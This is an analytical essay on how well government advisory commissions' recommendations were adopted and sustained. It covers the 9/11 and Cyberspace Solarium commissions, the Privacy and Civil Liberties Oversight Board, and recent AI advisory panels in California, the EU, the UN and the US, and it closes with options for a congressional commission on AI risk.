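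Tama replies that advisory bodies can be held responsible for whether their advice is adopted, but not for how it is carried out. This is a good defense against part of Zegart's complaint, since the commission asked for a strong director and Congress created a weak one. It is less convincing as a general defense of this commission, because its members spent more than a year campaigning over how the government carried out their advice, and they graded the results.

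The reply does not answer Pillar. As Dahl points out, Tama counts a commission as successful even if its reforms have no positive effect, so a harmful proposal scores as well as a wise one. That may be reasonable in a study of influence, but it does not show whether the advice was good.

Later events have not settled the question either. The House committee considers the adopted reforms largely successful because no attack on the scale of September 11 has followed, though it acknowledges that luck, alert citizens and foreign help also stopped plots. Hoffman (2026), in *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, warned the committee not to treat the absence of another catastrophe as proof that the system works.

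A narrower test is whether the reforms fixed the failures the commission described. In December 2009 a passenger tried to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit. The CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had information about him, but their staff had not searched all the available databases or connected the information. The right people had access to it, which was an improvement on 2001, but the new center did not ensure that they used it. Because Congress never created a stronger director, neither the commission's defenders nor its critics can prove whether one would have corrected this.

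Falkenrath admired the commission's history of the attacks but thought its recommendations were "not tightly coupled to its analysis." Commissioners can address this because they finish their analysis before Congress or any agency can dilute the result. Before publishing, they could have someone outside the commission work through how each main proposal would have changed the events in their report.

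## What happens to advice that asks too much or loses its protectors

The 9/11 Commission warned that its proposals for reorganizing Congress might be among the hardest to carry out. It wanted much stronger intelligence committees and, in each chamber, one committee with the main responsibility for homeland security. Congress passed two major laws based on the commission's other advice but made only small changes to its own organization. Later commissions that asked Congress to reorganize itself have had no more success.

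### Asking Congress to give up power

In 2004, the leaders of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) answered to 88 congressional committees and subcommittees. Preparing for so many hearings and briefings takes up officials' time. Each committee also sees only part of the department, which makes it hard to judge the department's overall priorities.

In January 2005 the House made its temporary homeland security committee permanent. The Senate had already added homeland security to the name and duties of an existing committee. But other committees kept oversight of large parts of the department, including immigration and, in the Senate, the Coast Guard and airport security. The commission's former members gave these changes a B on their 2005 report card, which seems generous. In 2014, Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton found that the number of committees and subcommittees overseeing the department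 had risen to 92. Other counts exceed 100, depending on what they include.

The intelligence proposals did worse. The commission had suggested letting a single committee in each chamber both authorize and appropriate intelligence money. The Senate voted in October 2004 to create an appropriations subcommittee for intelligence, a weaker version of the idea, but never set it up.

The Solarium Commission asked each chamber for a select committee on cybersecurity, and five years later Ma found that Congress had "no appetite" for one. Congress also ignored the commission's call to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave legislators technical advice until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Congress relies on its auditors and research service instead, which Ma considers inadequate.

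A committee chair who gives up jurisdiction loses hearings, staff and influence over the agencies and companies involved. No president or court can force the change, and few voters would notice it. The same chairs decide what happens to the commission's other bills, so it has good reason not to press them too hard. Some overlap is also useful, because a second committee can ask questions the first has neglected.

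This kind of failure is easy to predict because the people who must approve the proposal would lose power under it. A commission that makes the proposal anyway should aim for January of an odd-numbered year, when a new House adopts its rules. The House made its homeland security committee permanent in January 2005, and the next chance comes in January 2027.

### Asking companies to pay

Solarium also asked Congress to make companies that assemble finished software and devices liable for certain security failures. In January 2025 the departing cyber director, Harry Coker, said his office had prepared ideas on software liability for the next administration and Congress. By that October the United States still had no liability law, national privacy law or general federal requirement to tell consumers about data breaches, all of which the commission had asked for.

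These proposals would have imposed costs on companies that could organize against them, while spreading the benefits over millions of customers. Such advice does better when a regulator can act without Congress. For example, the commission wanted to add cybersecurity reporting to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting. The Securities and Exchange Commission instead issued rules requiring public companies to disclose serious cyber incidents, and Ma counts the recommendation as implemented.

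When a law leaves its main definitions to a later rule, opponents get a second chance to weaken it. In 2022, Congress passed a law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but it left many of the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA was still working on the final rules in October 2025, after legislators had criticized the drafts as too broad and burdensome.

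### A board without members

A new office can also exist for years without being able to do its job. The director of national intelligence and the National Cyber Director both lack firm control over other agencies' budgets. A law may create this problem if it lists duties to coordinate, review and advise but has no clause that settles what happens when an agency head refuses.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board often lacks the members it needs to act. The 9/11 Commission wanted a board to check that new counterterrorism powers did not erode civil liberties. Congress created one inside the White House in 2004, and the president could dismiss its members at will. In 2007 a Democratic member, Lanny Davis, resigned after White House officials heavily edited the board's first report to Congress.

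Later that year, Congress made the board an independent agency. It gave the five members six-year terms, required Senate confirmation and allowed no more than three members from one party. These rules were meant to protect the board, but they also made its seats harder to fill. The old members' terms ended in January 2008, and the Senate confirmed nobody to replace them until August 2012. The board therefore had no members when Glenn Hastedt described it as virtually invisible in the June 2012 roundtable by Holsti and colleagues.

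The board was more useful once it had members. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In January 2014 the board's majority concluded that the program lacked a proper legal basis and should end. It found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Snowden's disclosures probably mattered more than the board's report, but the board could check the government's claims against classified files, which most critics could not do.

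The board had no quorum for most of 2017 and 2018. It needs three members to open an inquiry or finalize recommendations, according to The Record. In January 2025, The Record reported that the White House had told the board's three Democratic members to resign by January 23 or be fired. The fifth seat was already vacant, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), so the firings left only Beth Williams, a Republican.

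Two of the three fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the firings were illegal, because allowing such firings would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). But the law does not expressly require the president to have a reason to remove a member, and the administration argued that Congress had therefore not restricted his power. That July, the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended Walton's ruling during the appeal. The court then put the case on hold because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a similar dispute over the Federal Trade Commission (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues' *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025).

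The Supreme Court decided that dispute in June 2026, ruling that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). In November, James still urged the appeals court to protect the privacy board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026). Four days later, a panel of that court considered removals at two small government boards, probably including this one (Birle, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, 2026). The Supreme Court's ruling makes a victory for the fired members unlikely, and even an explicit clause against removal might not have saved them.

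The board's staff kept working. In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, the board had adopted a policy that lets staff finish and publish reports as long as one member remains. Williams defended the arrangement, arguing that members had always relied on professional staff and that a full board had approved the projects under way.

One of those projects concerned Section 702, a surveillance law that lets the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. The government also collects messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners. In 2023 the board's majority wanted officials to get court approval before reading the results of searches for Americans in the data. Williams was one of two members who disagreed. In April 2026, just before the law was due to expire, a staff report largely praised Section 702, and civil liberties groups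 questioned whether the findings were valid (Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026)).

Readers in 2023 could compare the majority's arguments with the dissent. The staff's 2026 analysis may be sound, but no member from the other side was left to object to it. Under the policy, the board kept producing reports, but they lacked the disagreement that had made earlier ones worth reading.

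A sponsor who wants a watchdog to survive should therefore plan for empty seats and not rely only on fixed terms. Congress can, for example, assign some of the same checks to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and whose head the president cannot simply fire. Trouble usually shows first on a board's website, where the list of members gets shorter and new inquiries stop.

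### What the government reversed in 2025

Ma's count of implemented Solarium recommendations fell by ten in 2025, mostly because of budget cuts, departures and leadership vacancies. Only the top category shrank and the other four grew, including the bottom two, although CyberScoop's *US ‘slipping’ on cybersecurity, annual Cyberspace Solarium Commission report concludes* reported a drop in every category. At least eight recommendations fell below the top two categories, so some of the setbacks were more than slight.

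CISA lost nearly a third of its workforce. The White House proposed cutting its fiscal year 2026 budget by almost 17 percent, while the House Appropriations Committee approved a 5 percent cut. CISA's office for joint planning with industry, which Congress created at Solarium's request, had more than 300 participating organizations but too few staff to add the hundreds more it had planned. Lapsed contracts also kept national laboratories from analyzing data from CyberSentry, a program that monitors critical networks for intruders.

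The administration called CISA's work on online disinformation censorship and said the agency should return to protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure. That could justify closing the disinformation programs, but it doesn't explain the losses at the planning office and CyberSentry, which both protect critical infrastructure.

The **Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center** combined intelligence on cyber threats from different agencies. The Solarium commission wanted Congress to strengthen it and establish it in law, and the Biden administration revived it in fiscal year 2022. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced she was closing it as part of a reorganization that would cut her office's staff by 40 percent. She called the office bloated and said some of its centers duplicated work done elsewhere.

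She had a reasonable case for merging some of this work. The FBI leads another cyber center with staff from more than 30 agencies, and Solarium itself had wanted closer integration of the government's cyber centers. But the closure ended monthly classified briefings for companies that run critical infrastructure. In a merger, someone else would have had to take over those briefings.

The State Department opened its cyber bureau in April 2022, and Congress wrote it into law that December. The first ambassador to lead it, Nathaniel Fick, left on the day President Trump took office, and nine months later Trump had not nominated a successor. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio proposed a reorganization that lowered the bureau's rank and split up its experts, arguing that the whole department had become bloated and slow. The government also canceled more than $175 million in cyber aid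 to other countries.

Ma moved this recommendation from full to partial implementation. The law was still in force and kept the bureau open, but it did not protect the bureau's staff, money or rank. The bureau continued to represent the United States at the United Nations, where countries agreed that July on a permanent forum for cyber issues.

For almost twenty years, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council let companies and officials discuss threats without following FACA's rules on open meetings and records. DHS ended it in March 2025 as part of the administration's effort to shrink the federal bureaucracy. Companies then shared less because they feared sensitive information could become public. The council cost little compared with an agency like CISA, so closing it could not have saved much.

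None of the four had recovered by the time of Ma's October 2025 report. It was still the latest report listed in CSC 2.0's *Annual Assessments* in mid-2026, so there is no newer score.

Some related work survived. Appropriators in both chambers rejected a $325 million cut to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes widely used security standards, and proposed more money instead. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats expired on September 30, 2025, but Congress revived it temporarily that November. The federal contract for the main public catalogue of software flaws came within 24 hours of lapsing in 2025. By September 2026 the catalogue was still running and CISA had published a plan to improve its data, although outside experts were skeptical (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

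In January 2025 President Biden ordered federal contractors to give CISA evidence that they had developed their software securely, but President Trump removed that requirement five months later. A law is harder to undo than an order, but the work it authorizes can still stop without a vote if the law expires, a leadership post stays vacant or a contract isn't renewed.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

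The government can remove experts even faster when no statute establishes their board. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 to investigate major cyber incidents, much as another federal board investigates plane crashes. Its members were senior officials and private-sector experts. It was permanent, so it did not fit Jordan Tama's definition of a commission, but like a commission it could only advise.

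In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, after Chinese hackers used weaknesses in the company's systems to read the email of senior American officials. But the board had no subpoena power and depended on companies to cooperate. The Biden administration had asked Congress in 2023 to establish the board in law and give it that power, but Congress had not done so.

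By January 2025 the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into major American telephone companies. On January 20, the day Trump took office, the acting secretary of homeland security ended the terms of everyone on the department's advisory committees, including this board. He wrote in a memo that the purpose was to eliminate the misuse of resources. His decision stopped the Salt Typhoon inquiry, though that is unlikely to have been the main aim, because it applied to all the committees at once.

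The board had not yet reported. Ma writes that major telephone companies learned of the breach from the press before federal agencies warned them, a failure of the kind the board could have examined. A new administration could reasonably have wanted its own members, but it could have let the existing ones finish this case first.

Before relying on a standing board, a commission should check what document created it and who can dismiss its members. A board created by executive order, with members a cabinet secretary can dismiss, may not survive a change of president, however good its work is.

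### Are organizational changes harder?

Hastedt expected organizational changes to face more problems than changes to budgets or personnel, and the Solarium record allows a rough test. The table lists ten proposals that the government had adopted at least in part, and gives Ma's account of their condition in October 2025. It adds a category to Hastedt's, for new powers and duties that don't require a new office.

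| Type | Proposal | Condition in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | National Cyber Director | In office, but unable to enforce decisions |
| Organization | State Department cyber bureau | No ambassador; staff and money cut |
| Organization | Joint planning office at CISA | Open, but too short of staff to expand |
| Organization | Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center | Closed |
| Budget | Separate funding category for Cyber Command | In use, with $1.6 billion appropriated |
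| Budget | More support for NIST | A fifth of the workforce fired; appropriators opposed further cuts |
| Budget | Steady funding for research on new technology | $2.2 billion in research funds frozen |
| Personnel | Civilian cybersecurity reserve | Army pilot authorized |
| Powers and duties | Subpoenas to find owners of vulnerable systems | In use; CISA contacted more than 3,000 organizations |
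| Powers and duties | Disclosure of cyber incidents by public companies | In force |

All four organizational changes had serious problems, as Hastedt predicted, but so did two of the three budget changes. One personnel change is too few to judge. The ten proposals were chosen because their outcomes are clear, so they can only suggest a pattern.

The comparison also favors budget proposals because the ones Congress adopts already had strong support. Congress tends to reject large spending requests at the start, as it did with most of the research funding the AI commission wanted. Creating an office costs less, so Congress can agree to it before deciding how much the office should be able to do.

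Hastedt's categories also overlap. A new office needs leadership, staff and a budget, and it can fail if it loses any of them. The State Department bureau lost some of each. Organizational changes may fail more often because they depend on personnel and budget decisions that the government has to make every year.

The new powers and duties did best, perhaps because they went to agencies that already had the lawyers, staff and budgets to use them. CISA's subpoenas drew far less attention than the cyber director's office, but they led to warnings for thousands of organizations with vulnerable equipment.

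Hastedt also wondered whether implementation depends on a champion inside the organization. The cyber director's office supports that idea because it relies heavily on its head's standing with the president. Sean Cairncross, who took over in August 2025, had been a close ally of Trump but lost favor as he clashed with other officials over AI security, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026). The director's legal powers were the same in November 2026 as when he arrived. CISA's subpoena power doesn't depend on its director's relationship with the White House, although the agency needs enough staff to use it.

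## What became of the advice of recent AI panels

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on the risks of advanced AI and asked three experts how the state should approach the problem instead. They reported in June 2025, and that September he signed a law that drew on their report. AI panels set up by the European Union, the United Nations and the US federal government also published detailed advice, but none led to a law as quickly.

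### The veto in California

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the vetoed bill, SB 1047, which covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. According to *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis of the bill that followed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and created a state board to oversee the rules.

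In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He wanted a policy based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

The three experts were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. Researchers from their institutions did much of the writing. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and finished in June.

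In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill. They set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify," by which they meant making companies disclose more and letting outsiders check the disclosures. They argued that governments should not depend on an industry's own account of its risks, citing tobacco companies, which had suppressed research on theirs. They also supplied the evidence Newsom had asked for, including the example of the AI company Anthropic, which in May 2025 had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. The safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

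### What the report changed in the bill

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) shows that it then consisted of a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute and protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. Both ideas came from SB 1047. The state senate passed this modest version by 37 votes to 0 in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

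On July 8, three weeks after the final report, Wiener amended the bill to add most of its safety requirements. The table compares the earlier bill, the working group's advice and the law.

| Subject | SB 53 before the report | Working group's advice | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Nothing | Disclose risks and how companies reduce them | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
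| Testing before release | Nothing | Disclose tests, and how independent the outside testers were | Large developers must publish summaries, including the extent of outside testing |
| Independent research | Nothing | Protect outside researchers from bans and lawsuits | Nothing |
| Incidents | Nothing | Require developers to report and let users report | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may report |
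| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting critical risks | Consider covering dangers that break no law, and weigh including contractors | Covers such dangers, but only for employees who work on safety risks |
| Computing cluster | A group to plan it | Not among the eight principles | A group to plan it |

The law follows the working group's advice most closely on incident reporting. The group had recommended combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and starting with a short list of harms so that serious reports would not be lost among minor ones. The law does both. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must review those from developers and may review those from the public.

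Late amendments, however, left the list of reportable incidents very short. The July version required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves and that would let a thief run a copy. Under the final law, a theft counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, by which time the report would be of little use as a warning.

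The whistleblower protections also shrank. The July version covered contractors, who often do the safety testing, but the final amendments removed them, according to the committee's September analysis. For its article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener why the late changes were made, and he could not recall the details. His office then said it could not name the people and organizations involved.

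In July, the Assembly committee had also added a requirement for yearly independent audits, starting in 2030, and cited the working group's support for outside assessment. The requirement was removed in September. The working group had mainly asked for a legal safe harbor for researchers who test models without a company's permission, which never entered the bill. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires annual audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

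A few changes made the bill stronger. The July version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the final law lowered the casualty threshold to 50. But most of the September changes favored developers. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and let companies send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing the assessments.

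Adam Billen, whose organization Encode co-sponsored the bill, told a hearing that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others, according to a CalMatters transcript. Newsom could therefore shape the result both by commissioning the advice and then by negotiating how much of it to accept.

### How much credit the working group deserves

Most of the ideas in SB 53 predated the report. SB 1047 already included safety protocols, whistleblower protections, audits and the computing cluster. The working group's main contribution was to support a version Newsom would sign, in which companies disclose their safety practices but the state does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

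Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was that it concentrated on the largest models, but SB 53 does too, so that objection can't fully explain why he accepted the new law. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue. The working group had advised against using computing power alone, and had warned against relying on a company's size because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. The revenue test means that the heavier duties don't depend on computing power alone, but it makes them depend on company size.

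Both sides quoted the report. Three trade associations cited its warning about company size when they asked for changes to the bill. Anthropic cited the report's "trust but verify" principle in support of the bill, and said the requirements would formalize what Anthropic and many competitors already did. Being useful to both sides probably helped the report's influence, but it also allowed a politician to claim to follow the report while leaving out the parts that companies disliked most.

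A US Senate vote may also have led Wiener to expand SB 53. On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a federal budget bill. Wiener expanded SB 53 a week later. He might have waited, or asked for less, if the moratorium had still been pending.

Even so, there is good evidence that the report mattered. The July analysis sets passages from the report beside the provisions they inspired, and the sponsors did the same in a letter in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The final text also mentions the report in its findings. Newsom had blocked the earlier bill, and in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) he presented the new one as building on his experts' recommendations. He had an incentive to say so, because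 the report made his change of position look consistent. The three experts were more cautious, saying only that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

The law took effect in January 2026, and it is too early to judge its implementation. California's justice department had estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without new money. By January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce its first summary of incidents, and the attorney general must produce one of whistleblower reports. The state's technology department must also recommend any changes to the definitions of who is covered. If the incident summary is empty, the models could have been safe or the definition of an incident could have been too narrow.

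### The European Union's red lines

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group's work, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the group had to produce ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment.

Companies supplied 23 of the 52 members, and trade associations brought industry's share to half. Only four members specialized in ethics. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, worked with Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando on a list of "red lines," uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the list included scoring citizens as in China, automatic facial identification, AI systems that hide that they are AI, and research on autonomous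 weapons.

The final guidelines, published in April 2019, called these uses concerns and no longer used the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable". Metzinger blamed the industry members, and Ursula Pachl, who represented a European consumer organization, named the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Both accounts come from members who lost the argument, but the removal of the two terms supports them. In an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud", though he still thought they were the best in the world.

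People outside industry also pushed for cuts. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including AI systems that become too intelligent to control. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed in. The group reduced the section to a footnote, where it wrote that many members considered such risks unrealistic.

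The guidelines were voluntary, and critics expected little from them. In *Laying down the law on AI*, Access Now, a digital rights group with a member on the panel, called them only a first step. But in its second report, in June 2019, the panel asked for a ban on mass scoring of individuals. Pachl and the head of Digitaleurope had shared responsibility for drafting the report. The panel finished its work in July 2020 with a checklist that companies could use to assess their own systems.

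The Commission then used the guidelines as raw material for legislation. When it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it said that the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, derived from the group's guidelines. The final act, adopted in 2024, lists the group's seven requirements in its preamble. Most of them became legal duties for high-risk systems:

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Treatment in the AI Act |
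|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Duty to design systems that people can oversee |
| Technical robustness and safety | Duties on risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Duty to manage the quality of data; privacy left mainly to existing law |
| Transparency | Duties to keep records and give instructions to users |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Duty to check data for bias |
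| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Documentation, assessments and fines |

Several of the deleted red lines also returned in the act. It bans social scoring and police use of real-time facial recognition in public, with exceptions to the police ban for serious crimes and threats. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The act does not cover military uses, including autonomous weapons.

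The expert group deserves more credit for the duties than for the bans. The Commission traced the duties to the group's guidelines, while the European Parliament and civil liberties groups fought for years over facial recognition. Even the long-term risks returned to the debate after ChatGPT made general-purpose AI a political issue. Legislators added rules for the most powerful models, and the act's preamble mentions problems in controlling them. Members who lose an argument inside a panel can still win it later in a legislature, but outsiders learned what this panel had rejected only because Metzinger and Pachl made their objections public.

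The EU adopted the act five years after the guidelines. In November 2025, before the duties for high-risk systems had taken effect, the Commission proposed postponing them.

### The United Nations' two new bodies

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a 39-member High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body's final report of September 2024, made seven main proposals: an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue among governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network to train officials and researchers, a global fund for poorer countries, a framework for sharing data, and an AI office in the UN secretariat. It did not recommend an international agency with power to inspect or regulate.

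Three days later, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised to create the scientific panel and the dialogue. Diplomats had been negotiating it for months, so the final report can't have been their main source, although the advisory body had published an interim version the previous December. Governments asked the secretary-general only for options on the fund. They did not commit to the standards exchange, data framework or AI office in the form the body had proposed.

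The General Assembly set up the two new bodies, a scientific panel and a dialogue, in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel must summarize the evidence every year without telling governments what to do. The assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can bind a government or a company, so even if both succeed, states would still have to make the rules.

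### Federal forums, a task force and a board

In late 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine closed forums on AI with company executives, researchers and advocates. In May 2024, the four senators published a roadmap in which they endorsed the AI commission's goal of $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research and asked the Senate's committees to write bills on many other subjects. Congress never appropriated close to that sum or passed a broad AI law, and Schumer's party lost its Senate majority in November 2024.

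In February 2024, House leaders created an AI task force with twelve members from each party. It made 89 recommendations that December, about two weeks before it expired with that Congress. One was to study whether federal law should override state AI laws. Five months later, without waiting for a study, the House voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate later removed the moratorium.

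All the members of both groups were legislators, so neither was a commission in Tama's sense. Unlike the legislators on the Solarium Commission, the task force's members had no defense bill still to come that year and would have had to start again in a new Congress.

The Department of Homeland Security set up its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI. The board's 22 members included private citizens, among them the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. That November, the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that suggested how AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators should divide responsibility for safety.

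The AI board lost its members in the dismissals of January 20, 2025, which also stopped the investigation of Salt Typhoon. In a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers but asked the Department of Homeland Security to reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified replacements. The department instead abolished the board and seven other advisory bodies on March 7, according to its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). Like the Cyber Safety Review Board, the AI board had no basis in statute.

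Fei-Fei Li served on this board and also led the California group. Within a year, she helped produce a framework that companies could ignore and a report on related questions that fed into a law, so her expertise can't explain the different outcomes.

### Why California's advice moved faster

California already had a bill moving through the legislature when the working group reported, so Wiener could add the advice to it within weeks. The European group had no such bill, and its proposals had to go through two more years of preparation and three of negotiation. Congress had many AI bills in 2024, but they did little to advance the federal groups' advice. A pending bill seems to help most when its author needs the panel's advice to win over someone who can block it.

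The California governor who commissioned the report also had the power to act on it, and he could not easily dismiss the findings of experts he had chosen himself. The European Commission was in a similar position, because it alone can propose most EU laws. Guterres could convene experts and publish their report, but only governments could create what the experts proposed. Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule, but to pass a law he needed the House, the president and usually 60 senators.

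California's working group also had a relatively narrow question. It concentrated on how to govern frontier models and left out jobs, the environment and many kinds of misuse, while the House task force covered topics ranging from farming to intellectual property. Panels with a broad scope can still shape policy, as the Solarium Commission did.

These are only a few cases, and they differ in other ways. One party controlled California's legislature and governorship, for example, so the state avoided the divided government that is a common obstacle in Washington. The proposals that succeeded also tended to require little of the people who had to accept them. UN members accepted a panel that can't tell them what to do, and California's largest AI companies accepted disclosures that several of them already made. California dropped the audits, which would have let outsiders check whether a company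 was following its own safety framework.

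## Designing a commission on AI risk

A national commission on AI risk would have to persuade a divided government, whereas California's experts advised a governor who could act on their report within months. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump has two more years in office, and in September 2026 he dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

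### The proposals of 2026

In October, Zoë Baird, a former chief executive of the Markle Foundation and adviser to the commerce secretary, called for a congressional commission on AI risk. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes four questions for it to answer: what the federal government should do, what AI companies and their business customers should be responsible for, how companies and agencies should share information about risks, and which international agreements are most urgent.

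Two bipartisan bills would create commissions on related subjects. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds proposed one on AI and the economy in March, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Sara Jacobs introduced a House version in April. In July, Senators Ted Cruz and Raphael Warnock proposed one on the ethics of emerging technologies, which States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026) describes.

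| | Baird | Warner-Rounds and Obernolte-Jacobs | Cruz-Warnock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Government's role in controlling AI risk | Jobs, training, taxes and competitiveness | Ethics of AI, robotics, biotechnology and neurotechnology |
| Members | Committee leaders, former officials, industry, public interest groups and independent experts | 10 voting members, plus 4 deputy secretaries without votes | 17 experts |
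| Powers | Not specified | Hearings and subpoenas | Hearings and reports |
| Money | Not specified | $5.25 million | $2 million a year for five years |
| Deadlines | First report in six months | Interim report in 7 months, final report in 13 | Closes in 2032 |
| Status | Published proposal | In committee in both chambers | In committee in the Senate |

A sponsor could reuse details of the economy commission's design. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish the Economy of the Future Commission*, each of the four party leaders in Congress must choose at least one legislator from a relevant committee. According to Congress.wiki (2026), which also gives the budget, the commission would be exempt from FACA and FOIA, the laws on open meetings and public records. It would close within 120 days of its final report (PolicyRisk, *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*).

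The ethics commission would outlast Tama's four-year limit and work more like a standing council.

Neither bill has come close to passing. Congress.wiki lists no progress on the Senate economy bill since its introduction, and LegiScan's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the House version went to five committees. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce any that haven't passed by early January. Cruz will also lose the chairmanship of the Senate Commerce Committee, which has his bill.

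Only Baird's commission would have AI risk as its main subject. A broad mandate can push that subject aside, as the House task force of 2024 showed. The Center for AI Policy's *How Congress Dropped the Ball on AI Safety* criticized the task force's 273-page report for using the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote. The economy commission would also have little time for catastrophic risks. According to PolicyRisk, its interim report must estimate job changes over five and ten years for every six-digit industry code, of which there are about a thousand.

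The most practical starting point would be to put Baird's four questions into the Warner-Rounds bill, which already provides funding, deadlines and subpoena power. The bill's provisions on appointments, secrecy and the commission's closing date would still need changes.

### Starting without a disaster

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that companies were rushing to build AI that could improve itself and destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist still at the company, put the chance that AI would destroy humanity within a decade at more than ten percent. Both warnings appear in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from Senator Gallego's office. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the alarm that followed.

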